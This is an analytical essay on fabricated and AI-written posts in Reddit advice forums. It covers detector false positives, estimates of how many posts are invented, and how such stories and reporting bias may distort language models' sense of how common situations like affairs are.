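A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI. Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that several popular detectors had a higher rate for non-native English speakers, whose word choices tend to be more predictable. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product showed this difference only in texts under 300 words.

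Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked into complaints from autistic people that their writing is also mistaken for AI output. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 boards about autism and 12 general boards with similar personal stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism boards and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism boards. When the researchers dropped posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to exactly that length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher.

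In absolute terms, that is four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The detector is also very old, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from the board they posted on. Some of the flagged posts might really be AI-written, but not those from before language models were widely available. The result is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but a poor guide to how large it would be with a current detector. The cause is also unclear, since posts from the autism boards were, if anything, slightly less predictable on average.

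Shorter posts were also more likely to be flagged. About 45% of the posts in this collection had 300 words or fewer, even after the researchers excluded those under 1,000 characters. Setting a minimum length to make a detector more reliable would therefore leave a large share of ordinary posts unchecked.

### Moderators and crowds

Moderators have evidence that a text detector doesn't, such as the history of an account. The 15 moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were looking for AI writing, but some of their methods would also help detect invented stories. Twelve relied on patterns in the text, which the researchers described only vaguely to avoid helping cheats. Six looked at the account, for example to see whether a user's posts and replies seemed to come from different people. Four noticed departures from the usual style of their board, and four spotted factual errors.

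These cues vary in how useful they are for advice posts. A moderator of r/museum said that nobody is suddenly going to discover an unknown French academic painter of the 16th century, but there is no comparable record of marriages to check a story against. Factual knowledge helps where a story touches on law, medicine or dates, so it should help more on r/legaladvice than on r/relationship_advice. Account history could expose a narrator who is a father of three in one post and a student in the next. But Valentine avoided that by opening new accounts, and many sincere posters also use throwaway accounts so that their families won't recognise them.

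Moderators can also talk to the poster. A moderator of r/changemyview said the team always tries to do this and doesn't simply trust detection tools. Another, from r/explainlikeimfive, might watch an account for a while before banning anyone. These checks reduce false accusations, but they take time, and someone building a dataset years later can't do them. Most of the moderators were confident that their methods worked, but nobody measured whether they did. Lloyd and colleagues worried that newcomers, minorities and non-native speakers might be suspected more often.

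*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) measured how well a crowd can identify AI-generated content, though in images and video rather than text. On r/RealOrAI, users try to work out whether an image or clip is genuine. Some submitters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it after at least 12 hours. The study compared the crowd's view with the answer for 285 such posts, and the crowd was right 72.3% of the time. It mistook 55 of 166 genuine items for AI (about a third) and missed 24 of 119 AI items (about a fifth).

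Over the year of data, the odds that the crowd would call a genuine item AI rose by about 16% a month. The crowd also seemed to get better at catching AI items, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. The simplest explanation is that users became more suspicious of everything. They had come to a board devoted to finding fakes, and submitters may have picked items that were hard to judge, so the error rates can't be assumed to hold for advice posts. But a similar shift could make "this is fake" comments unreliable as labels, because an increase in them might reflect more fabrication or just more suspicion.

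Elmas also classified the reasons people gave. About 70% concerned how the item looked or sounded, such as odd lighting or anatomy, and only 4% involved tracing it to its source, which is usually much stronger evidence. The newspaper editor who recognised the *Simpsons* plot in "Dear Abby" did the same kind of tracing. Tracing works well for borrowed plots and urban legends, but it can't expose a story someone made up from scratch.

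### Filtering 100,000 posts

A made-up example shows how to check whether an imperfect detector is better than none for a dataset builder. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 advice posts in a collection are invented, and that language models wrote 2,000 of the invented posts and drafted or polished 3,000 of the true ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki's calibration of Fast-DetectGPT can be used to estimate the error rates. Human posts scored −0.11 on average (standard deviation 1.02), and GPT-4o's posts scored 2.37 (standard deviation 0.90). If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff of about 1.57 wrongly flags 5% of human posts and catches 81% of GPT-4o's. The same cutoff catches only 45% of GLM-5.2's. A stricter cutoff of about 2.26 flags just 1% of human posts but catches only 55% of GPT-4o's.

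With the 5% cutoff and GPT-4o's catch rate, the filter discards 4,350 of the 87,000 true stories that people wrote themselves and 2,430 of the 3,000 that a model helped with. It also discards 400 of the 8,000 invented stories that people wrote and 1,620 of the 2,000 that AI wrote.

| Filter | True stories lost | Inventions removed | Inventions kept | Inventions as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
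| None | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10.0% |
| 5% false positives, GPT-4o text | 6,780 | 2,020 | 7,980 | 8.8% |
| 5% false positives, GLM-5.2 text | 5,700 | 1,300 | 8,700 | 9.4% |
| 1% false positives, GPT-4o text | 2,520 | 1,180 | 8,820 | 9.2% |
| Perfect detector of AI writing | 3,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8.4% |

All of these filters, even the perfect detector, remove more true stories than invented ones. They would also disproportionately remove true stories by non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to tidy their English, so the remaining collection would contain less about their lives.

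The outcome depends heavily on the share of invented posts that language models wrote. If they wrote 8,000 of the 10,000, the filter in the second row would remove 6,580 invented posts and lower the invented share to 3.9%. It would also remove the same 6,780 true stories, a loss some builders might accept.

A filter aimed at invention itself would avoid the mismatch, but it would need to be very accurate. If the 79% accuracy from the research on lying held on forums, with the same error rate for true and invented posts, the filter would remove 7,900 of the 10,000 invented posts but also 18,900 true ones.

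## How many advice posts are fabricated?

The benefit of filtering out fabricated posts depends on how many there are. No published study appears to have estimated the share of posts that are fabricated directly, probably because pseudonymous posts are hard to verify. Several studies estimate how many Reddit posts language models write, but these estimates only loosely constrain the share that is fabricated, because people can also use models to write up true stories or invent stories without them.

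### Why researchers treat the posts as real

Most studies of r/AmItheAsshole describe its posts as real without further discussion. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) calls the forum "an excellent source" of such dilemmas. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* uses it as a source of "real-world moral decision scenarios". For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, when anyone could already generate a dilemma with a chatbot. They left out posts that moderators had removed, which should have excluded some suspected fakes, but they list no filter for fabricated posts among the rest.

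Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller defence in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They analysed 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, each with at least five comments, and sorted the conflicts into 29 types, such as rudeness, broken promises and privacy violations. They then asked a sample of Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. Types that were common on the forum were mostly common in the survey too. The correlation was 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match), and the researchers had predicted at least 0.4. They concluded that the forum's dilemmas reflect "those encountered in real life".

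The survey is good evidence that Reddit doesn't attract a peculiar kind of quarrel, but much weaker evidence that the quarrels took place, because a hoaxer who wants to be believed will probably pick a familiar kind. The types are also broad. Forgetting to collect the dry cleaning and abandoning a partner on the morning of the wedding could both count as broken promises, so fabrication could make the stories within a type far more dramatic without changing how common the type is. Yudkin and colleagues mention Reddit's young users and Western slant when they discuss the limits of their data, but not invented posts.

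The researchers discarded 40 of the 550 survey answers because they were too short or came from ChatGPT, which had produced identical stories about a birthday party. Survey answers earn no upvotes, so some people apparently invent a dilemma just to avoid the effort of remembering one.

Fabrication matters less to a psychologist who only wants to study the verdicts. chavenet's *Philosophy doesn't only matter for the ivory tower* (2024) shared an early version of the study on MetaFilter, a discussion site, where one reader pointed out that philosophers' trolley problems are also made up, but people's judgments about them are still real. The same reader warned against using the posts to estimate what proportion of disputes concern relationships. That seems right. Yudkin and colleagues had outside participants judge 5,090 of the posts, and their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with Reddit's, a result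 that doesn't depend on whether the stories are true. But a language model trained on the posts learns from the stories as well as the verdicts.

Another reader in that discussion guessed that about half the posts were fake. A second guessed about 90%, reasoning that nearly every post touching on their own expertise was fake. Those posts may be a poor guide to the rest, since a dispute over who washes the dishes contains nothing for an expert to check. A third reader had written two true posts for the forum and had seen critics on Reddit dismiss a true letter to another advice column as definitely fake.

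### Estimates of AI writing

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI writing on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki tested AI detectors on Reddit posts and also estimated how much AI writing had increased there. More recent figures come from Pangram, which makes an AI detector, and the marketing news site PPC Land gives a full account of them. Each estimate covers a different set of posts.

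| Estimate | Posts covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | At least 250 tokens, on 51 large boards | 2022–2024 | No more than 4.16% in any quarter on any support board |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | At least 200 characters, on 29 support boards | 2021–22 against 2024–25 | AI share rose 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points more than on hobby boards |
| Pangram, as reported by PPC Land | At least 50 words, seen by users of its browser extension anywhere on Reddit | April to June 2026 | 11.6% |

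La Cava and colleagues counted a text as machine-generated only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. They didn't study r/AmItheAsshole, but they did study r/relationship_advice and r/AITAH, a separate board for the same kind of question. The 4.16% figure was for r/tifu in the second quarter of 2024, and neither advice board exceeded it in any quarter. Posts on support boards made up 81% of the long posts in the study but only 71% of the flagged ones, so AI posts were, if anything, a little rarer there than elsewhere. In an earlier study that La Cava and colleagues cite, Zhen Sun and colleagues estimated the share at about 2.5% across 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

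Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles La Cava and colleagues' estimate. They consider the stricter figure very conservative, and it probably does miss a lot of AI writing, but some of what it counts looks like error. The highest share of posts flagged on any board was 7.53%, on r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, though ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. The detector flagged comments on r/teenagers even earlier. Many of these were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suspect that primitive text generators wrote them, but teenagers seem at least as likely to have done so. The extra texts flagged at 0.95 are therefore a mixture of AI and human writing in unknown proportions.

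Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores instead of using a threshold. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the average for posts fell by 0.079 on support boards, such as r/relationship_advice and r/GriefSupport, and by 0.155 on hobby boards, such as r/knitting. Support posts had therefore become more machine-like relative to hobby posts, by about 0.075. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers divided it by how much higher a model's posts scored than human posts in their tests. The difference was 2.48 for GPT-4o, which gave a share of 3.0%, and 1.56 for GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, which gave 4.8%.

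The share of support posts that AI wrote depends on how many hobby posts it wrote. These percentages imply a share of 3% to 5% if AI wrote no hobby posts by the later period, and 8% to 10% if it wrote 5% of them. Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't give an absolute figure. The comparison also assumes that human writing would have changed in the same way on both kinds of board, which is a strong assumption given that the drop on hobby boards was twice as large as the whole effect. The share of hobby posts long enough to score also doubled, from 21% to 42%, though adjusting for length hardly changed the result for the informational boards in the same study.

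Pangram's data come from people who installed its browser extension and agreed to share what it scanned. About a million items came from five platforms, more than a third of them from Reddit. On Reddit, people had written 98.1% of the replies, so the 11.6% applies only to posts that start a thread. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports that 3% of Reddit items of 50 to 250 words were AI-written, compared with 13% of longer ones. Even at the same length, a post was 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-written.

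Most advice posts are fairly long and start a thread, so Pangram's higher figures are the relevant ones. But those figures cover all of Reddit, including boards where companies plant recommendations for chatbots to find. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the figures a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. But AI posts could also be overrepresented in the data if they do well in the voting, because people who browse Reddit mostly see posts that others have voted up.

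Timing probably explains part of the gap between Pangram's figure and the earlier ones. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a downloadable detector from the same company, on web pages from several years. It flagged 3.8% of .com pages in the first half of 2024 and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. If AI writing on Reddit grew at a similar rate, a board at 4% in 2024 would have reached about 10% by the time Pangram collected its data, which would make the two estimates fairly consistent.

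One moderator of r/AmItheAsshole guessed a far higher figure, that up to half of Reddit's content is made or reworked by AI. This is one person's impression of a very large site. "Reworked" includes true stories that someone tidied up with ChatGPT, and a detector may miss such light editing. Moderators also see the posts they remove, while Ibrahim and Zaki excluded deleted and removed posts before scoring. This exclusion could matter a great deal on r/AmItheAsshole, where moderators removed 78% of the posts in Reagle's 2022 sample.

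### Correcting for false positives

A detector's count includes human posts that it flagged by mistake and leaves out AI posts that it missed. Suppose that AI wrote a share $p$ of the posts, that the detector catches a share $s$ of AI text, and that its false positive rate is $f$. The share it flags is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

*Are You Getting Advice from a Human or Bot?*, published by Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector, reports that its detector flagged 8% of r/AmItheAsshole posts from 2019 and 12.54% from 2023. Convincing AI-written dilemmas must have been very rare in 2019. If all of the 8% were mistakes and the detector catches 95% of AI text, the true share for 2023 is (0.1254 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08), or about 5.2%.

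That means AI wrote 52 of every 1,000 posts and people wrote 948. The detector catches about 49 or 50 of the AI posts and wrongly flags 76 of the human ones, so about three-fifths of the posts it flags are human. If the false positive rate were zero, the true share of AI posts would be 13.2%. The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, which Originality.ai's figures don't establish.

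The detector's figures don't establish how many posts are fabricated, because it flagged no r/AmItheAsshole posts from 2020 to 2022. With a false positive rate of 8%, the chance of flagging none of even 100 human posts is about 1 in 4,000, and the correction formula gives an impossible share of −9%. Perhaps the samples for those years were tiny, or the company changed how it chose posts. The figures for r/relationship_advice are just as odd, peaking at 7.52% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month, and falling to 2.33% in 2023. Originality.ai also gives 30% for r/AmItheAsshole in November 2023 alone. The series is too unstable to rely on, and the corrected 5.2% is useful only as an illustration.

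The Pew study has a much better baseline. Its detector, Open Pangram, flagged between 1.0% and 1.1% of .com pages in each half-year of 2021 and 2022, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. A few of those pages may have been machine-made spam, but most were probably false positives. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the model behind its browser extension. Open Pangram is a different model, and its error rate on forum posts may differ from its rate on web pages. Still, it is worth allowing for a false positive rate of about 1%, a hundred times the one Pangram claims.

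Correcting for detector errors makes little difference to Pangram's own estimate. With a false positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 95%, the 11.6% becomes 11.3%. The correction matters much more for low figures. If a detector with the same error rates flags 2% of the posts on a board, the corrected share is only 1.1%. La Cava and colleagues' estimates are mostly in this low range, so false positives could account for a large part of them.

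### Votes for machine-like text

Dataset builders often select replies by score, so an AI-written reply has more influence on a dataset if it attracts votes. La Cava and colleagues compared comments flagged as AI-written with unflagged comments from the same board and month. On r/relationship_advice, the flagged comments scored significantly higher in ten of the months between December 2022 and November 2024, more months than on any other board.

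The average difference in those months was 0.28 on Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random flagged comment outscores a random unflagged one, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, the flagged comment would score higher 64% of the time. Flagged posts on r/AITAH also scored higher in four quarters, with a smaller difference of 0.15. On most other boards with a clear difference for posts, including r/tifu and r/changemyview, flagged posts scored lower.

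Readers who come for support may simply like the way chatbots write. On support boards, flagged comments expressed more warmth and appreciation than other comments and said less about experiences the writer had in common with the poster. They were also longer, averaging 339 words against 265. La Cava and colleagues didn't match comments by topic, length or author, so differences in any of these could account for some of the extra votes.

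False positives could produce the same pattern if fluent, conventional advice from people both looks machine-like and wins votes. Flagged comments on r/teenagers already outscored others in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which hints at this. The averages also include only statistically significant differences, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Voters on r/relationship_advice probably prefer machine-like advice, but the size of that preference is uncertain, and it may not be a preference for AI. Either way, someone who builds a dataset from only high-scoring replies will tend to keep more of the machine-like ones.

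### From AI writing to invention

The AI estimates can be turned into a range for fabricated posts, with some assumptions. Let $a$ be the share of posts that AI wrote, $v$ the share of those that are invented, and $h$ the share of human-written posts that are invented. The total share of fabricated posts is

$$av + (1-a)h$$

Detectors measure only $a$. The table uses Pangram's 11.6% for $a$, which assumes that advice boards are like Reddit as a whole, and includes several values for the other two quantities.

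| Human-written posts that are invented | 10% of AI-written posts invented | 50% invented | 90% invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 30% | 28% | 32% | 37% |

On these assumptions, at most 11.6% of posts are AI-written fabrications, and the share is that high only if nobody used AI to tell a true story. The total share of fabricated posts could be much higher, because people wrote the other 88.4% and could have invented any of them. The total therefore depends more on how often people invent stories without AI than on which detector is used. For *Scruples* and the TuringAdvice training set, whose posts predate ChatGPT, it depends almost entirely on how often people invent stories themselves.

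There is very little evidence on how many advice posts are fabricated. Of the seven Redditors quoted without disguise in Reagle's forthcoming book, one is probably a hoaxer. Even if the seven were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. The sample is not random, because Reagle favours old, widely shared stories with updates, and some hoaxers aim for that kind of fame.

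The number of posts on r/AmItheAsshole doesn't rule out a high share of fabrications. About 310 people as prolific as Valentine, with 43 posts each, could have fabricated 10% of the posts the forum received in 2020, and about 2,800 could have fabricated 90%. The forum has millions of members, so there could easily have been 310 such people. Even 2,800 is possible, but sincere posters, who have an obvious reason to use an advice forum, would then have been a small minority.

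The survey by Yudkin and colleagues might seem to set a limit, because a flood of invented posts should have weakened the match between the forum and everyday life. Suppose that true posts matched the survey perfectly, and that hoaxers chose types of conflict with no regard to how common they are, though with the same spread of frequencies. If a share $f$ of posts were invented, the expected correlation would be

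$$r = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{(1-f)^2+f^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an invented share of about 48%. Sampling error and real differences between Redditors and other Americans must also have lowered the correlation, so under these assumptions the share would be smaller. But hoaxers who write about ordinary types of quarrel, as Valentine often did, would barely lower the correlation, and the true share could then be higher than 48%. Everything researchers have measured so far is compatible with both extremes in the table, totals of 3% and 37%.

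## Do invented stories change what models believe about how common situations are?

Fabricated posts could make up 3% or 37% of the total without distorting a model's beliefs about how common situations are, as long as each kind of conflict accounts for about the same share of invented posts as of true ones. If a tenth of true posts and a tenth of invented ones concern in-laws, so do a tenth of all posts. Fabrication does distort those beliefs when hoaxers favour some plots over others, as CartoonsHateHer did with weddings.

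Nobody appears to have published a test of how fabricated advice posts affect a model's estimates of how common situations are. The closest evidence comes from studies of other unrepresentative text, such as romance novels and web pages about plane crashes.

### Text frequencies and real frequencies

In pretraining, suppose that a context $x$ appears many times in the corpus, that a continuation $y$ follows it with frequency $p(y \mid x)$, and that the model gives $y$ a probability of $q(y \mid x)$. The average loss is

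$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

which is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. If 6% of the posts that open with a husband acting strangely go on to reveal an affair, the ideal model gives that continuation a probability of 6%. At no point does training compare this figure with the behaviour of actual husbands.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the frequency of an event in text matches its frequency in life only if the training data consist of faithful reports and those reports cover events in proportion to how often they happen. Hoaxes violate the first condition, and even honest advice-seeking posts violate the second because people rarely ask for advice when nothing has gone wrong. Both problems make the frequencies in text differ from those in life, and a simple formula shows how much each contributes.

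Let $b$ be the share of real conflicts that involve some situation, say a secret affair, and suppose that people are $k$ times as likely to post about such a conflict as about any other. Its share of true posts is then

$$t = \frac{kb}{1-b+kb}$$

If a fraction $f$ of all posts are fabricated, and affairs appear in a share $u$ of those, the share in the whole corpus is

$$c = (1-f)\,t + f\,u$$

Suppose affairs come up in 0.5% of real conflicts, and people are ten times as likely to post about them as about other conflicts. Suppose also that 10% of posts are invented and 20% of those involve affairs. Affairs then make up about 4.8% of true posts and 6.3% of all posts. Selective posting has added 4.3 percentage points to their share, and fabrication only 1.5.

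The balance changes with $k$ and $f$. The table keeps the other numbers the same and includes the two extremes for $f$ from the end of the previous section.

| Times as likely to post | Share of true posts | Corpus share, 3% invented | 10% invented | 37% invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% |

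When $k$ is 10, fabrication adds more percentage points than selective posting once $f$ passes about 28%. When $f$ is 10%, fabrication adds more once $k$ falls below about 4.6. In the bottom row, honest posters write about affairs as often as hoaxers do, so fabrication makes no difference. If $k$ were higher still, hoaxes would lower the share of posts about affairs and bring the corpus slightly closer to real life.

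Invented posts mislead a model most about events that almost never happen. Suppose that one real conflict in a million involves a hospital baby swap, that people are 100 times as likely to post about a swap as about other conflicts, and that 0.5% of invented posts use that plot. If $f$ is 10%, about 85% of the posts about baby swaps would be invented, compared with 32% of the posts about affairs. A model would then learn about these families mostly from people who made their stories up. Still, posts about baby swaps would make up only 0.06% of the corpus, so they would do little damage to the model's general picture of family life.

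A dataset builder's filters can skew the mix further. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online relationship advice, picked out 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments leaned towards telling the poster to leave. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of these posts but 8% of the full collection. With infidelity and explicit thoughts of breaking up included, the share was 48% of these posts and 24% of the full collection. A builder who kept only posts on which commenters agreed this strongly would more than triple the share about controlling partners, even if every story were true. The 95% agreement rule for ETHICS may have had a similar effect.

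### Murders, plane crashes and green bananas

The posting factor $k$ is a simple way to express reporting bias, and outside advice forums it can be enormous. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with American figures for 2006:

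| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the web text covers many years and countries. But the contrast is so large that almost no correction would eliminate it.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to writers leaving out what readers already expect and dwelling on what they care about. They add that the bias differs between kinds of writing. This matters here because people post on r/AmItheAsshole to have disputes judged, so they are unlikely to describe a pleasant dinner with the in-laws.

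Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Similarly, a bride who posts that she can't believe her sister wore white to the wedding implies that sisters generally don't. A fabricated post includes the same clue, since the hoaxer wants to shock readers. A model that used such clues could learn from an invented story that the behaviour is unusual, even though the story made the behaviour more frequent in the corpus.

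Early language models did not make good use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, gave models sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared their scores for different verbs with how often Americans do, or undergo, each thing in a lifetime. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 2.94 for raw counts from web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, a model trained on web text, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the raw counts on some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. RoBERTa overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. BERT overestimated dying, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about people who have died.

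The models also exaggerated consequences. When Shwartz and Choi gave them a story to continue about a man who received a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested under one setting. Other settings produced more ordinary outcomes, such as having to pay on the spot. Overestimating how badly situations turn out could make a model's advice as harmful as overestimating how often they happen.

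Larger models overcame at least one form of the bias. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because readers already know that bananas are yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) showed that objects with one typical colour are less likely to have their colour mentioned. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested bigger models on 198 such objects. Picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in Google's book collection gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 scored 19.7%, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3%, and Google's largest PaLM model scored 80.8%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgments, while their match with the book counts levelled off or fell.

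One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that the prompt asked about "most" bananas. Writers who describe a green banana seldom claim that most bananas are green, so a large enough model might learn general statements separately from particular cases. If so, invented advice posts might do less to distort a model's beliefs about how common situations are, since nearly all of them describe particular cases.

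Naming a typical colour is much easier than estimating a rate, though. A model could know that most spouses are faithful and still estimate that 6% of conflicts involve an affair, rather than 0.5%. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that heavy coverage of unlikely events may be one reason models have trouble telling them from likely ones.

Size also helps less when the missing facts hardly appear in the corpus. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied image captions, whose writers seldom mention where objects are in relation to each other. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one huge collection did so. Across 32 versions of a model that matches images with captions, neither more data nor more parameters improved results on questions about these spatial relations. Some commercial models scored above 97% on the same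 test, but their makers have not published what the models were trained on. People seldom post about happy marriages, just as caption writers seldom mention where objects are, but researchers count happy marriages in surveys, and the results are on the web.

Kamath and colleagues found similar omissions in captions written by GPT-4. A chatbot asked for a dilemma might likewise repeat the forums' imbalances. If so, $u$ in the formula would be close to $t$, and AI-written stories would shift the corpus very little, unless the people prompting the chatbot asked for something outrageous.

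### How well models estimate real rates

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models' estimates with ten large sources of American data on subjects such as income, diabetes, drug use and arrests. They asked each question in two ways. First, they asked about a single person, as in "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its estimate. Second, they asked the model directly for the probability that a 16-year-old had used marijuana.

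Scores ranged from 0 (no better than an uninformed guess) to 100 (matching the data to within sampling error).

| Type of task | Best average, asked about a person | Best average, asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic given, such as age | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five characteristics given | 17 | 33 |

On 63 of the harder tasks, always giving the overall average, regardless of any characteristics, would have scored 46. The researchers say that if the scale had set this baseline as zero, all the models would have scored close to zero. The strongest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

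The low scores for questions about a single person partly reflect how the test works. Wagner and Abend argue that someone guessing whether a particular 16-year-old has used marijuana should always say "no" if most 16-year-olds have not, even if they know the exact rate. A model that did this would score badly. The scores for direct questions are therefore the better guide to what the models know, but they are also poor.

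The subjects that Plečko and colleagues describe don't include infidelity, divorce, abuse or family estrangement, which matter most for advice. Models could do worse on those because so much of the text about them is drama, or better because reporters often cite divorce statistics. Models' errors also don't always favour the sensational. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), models that generated survey answers for Colorado and Mississippi correctly described Coloradans as healthier than Mississippians, but underestimated the shares of people with no health insurance and with private insurance.

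Plečko and colleagues found that finetuning models on samples of the real survey data improved their estimates only a little. This suggests that estimates may be hard to shift in either direction, so invented stories might barely worsen them. The comparison is loose, because survey records are short and dry, whereas popular advice stories are long narratives that sometimes appear in training data in several copies.

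### What half a billion words of novels changed

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on invented text. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT from scratch with the same settings, on 2 billion words each. One copy trained only on Wikipedia. The other trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly popular genres such as romance and fantasy. They then hid words in passages that neither model had trained on and counted how often each model guessed them.

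| Test passages | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Replacing a quarter of the training text with fiction made the model only two points worse on factual writing. Some of that loss may come from training on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia. Even on Wikipedia passages, the model trained on novels was better at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "would", "know" and "want". It was worse at some first names, such as "michelle".

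The difference was much larger when the researchers had the models generate text without a topic. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, nests and hockey semi-finals. About half of the other model's 50 sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter narrated what characters did or thought. In one, a character says "i blame you" for "dating people and killing the culprits". Roughly three-quarters of the output resembled fiction, though novels supplied only a quarter of the training words. The sample is small, and the model generated text by repeatedly filling in a randomly hidden word, which may not reproduce its probabilities faithfully. Still, the result suggests that invented text can have little effect when the context is clearly factual but a large effect when the context leaves the genre open.

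The experiment did not test beliefs about the world. A model can produce more dialogue without raising its estimate of how often people kill each other. Novels are easy to tell from encyclopedia articles, which would help a model keep the two separate. A convincing hoax on r/relationship_advice looks like the true posts around it, so a model has much less information for telling them apart. Labels might make this easier, as the next section discusses.

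### Answering from statistics, advising from stories

The best reason to doubt that fabricated posts matter is that models also train on surveys, encyclopedias and news reports about divorce rates. Someone who asks a chatbot how many marriages involve infidelity may get a figure from one of these, even if the model was trained on many Reddit posts about affairs. Wagner and Abend favour asking models for probabilities directly because a model can then give an estimate that differs from the frequencies in its training text.

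Models often do better when asked this way. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models can describe how a group's answers divide more accurately than they can reproduce that division in their own answers, and called this a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same gap in most general-purpose models, although models that described a population well also tended to simulate it well. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the two methods disagreed on a group's most likely answer for a large fraction of questions. These studies mostly concern survey answers and choices in behavioural experiments, but they show that a model that gives a correct figure in one setting may not use it in another.

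It is also unclear how much models remember of particular surveys. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for results from the 2022 General Social Survey, a large American study, and told them to answer only if they genuinely recalled the figures. In ten attempts per question, all three always answered that they did not. This is weak evidence, because a model may be wrong about what it can recall, and it might have learned a rate from a news story without having learned the survey's exact table. Web search may not help either. When Plečko and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, it scored zero again on all of them.

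People seeking advice rarely ask directly how common something is. A user might write that her husband has started working late and guarding his phone, and ask how to bring it up. Any reply depends partly on how likely an affair is. Suppose this behaviour is ten times as common among husbands who are having an affair as among those who aren't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an affair are then ten times what they were before she mentioned it.

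| Starting estimate | Where it comes from | Estimate after her description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Real conflicts | 4.8% |
| 4.8% | True posts | 33% |
| 6.3% | Whole corpus, including inventions | 40% |

A reply based on the top row would probably mention a busy period at work, while a reply based on either of the other rows might start with the affair. Most of the difference again comes from selective posting. With these numbers, removing every fabricated post would lower the final estimate only from 40% to 33%.

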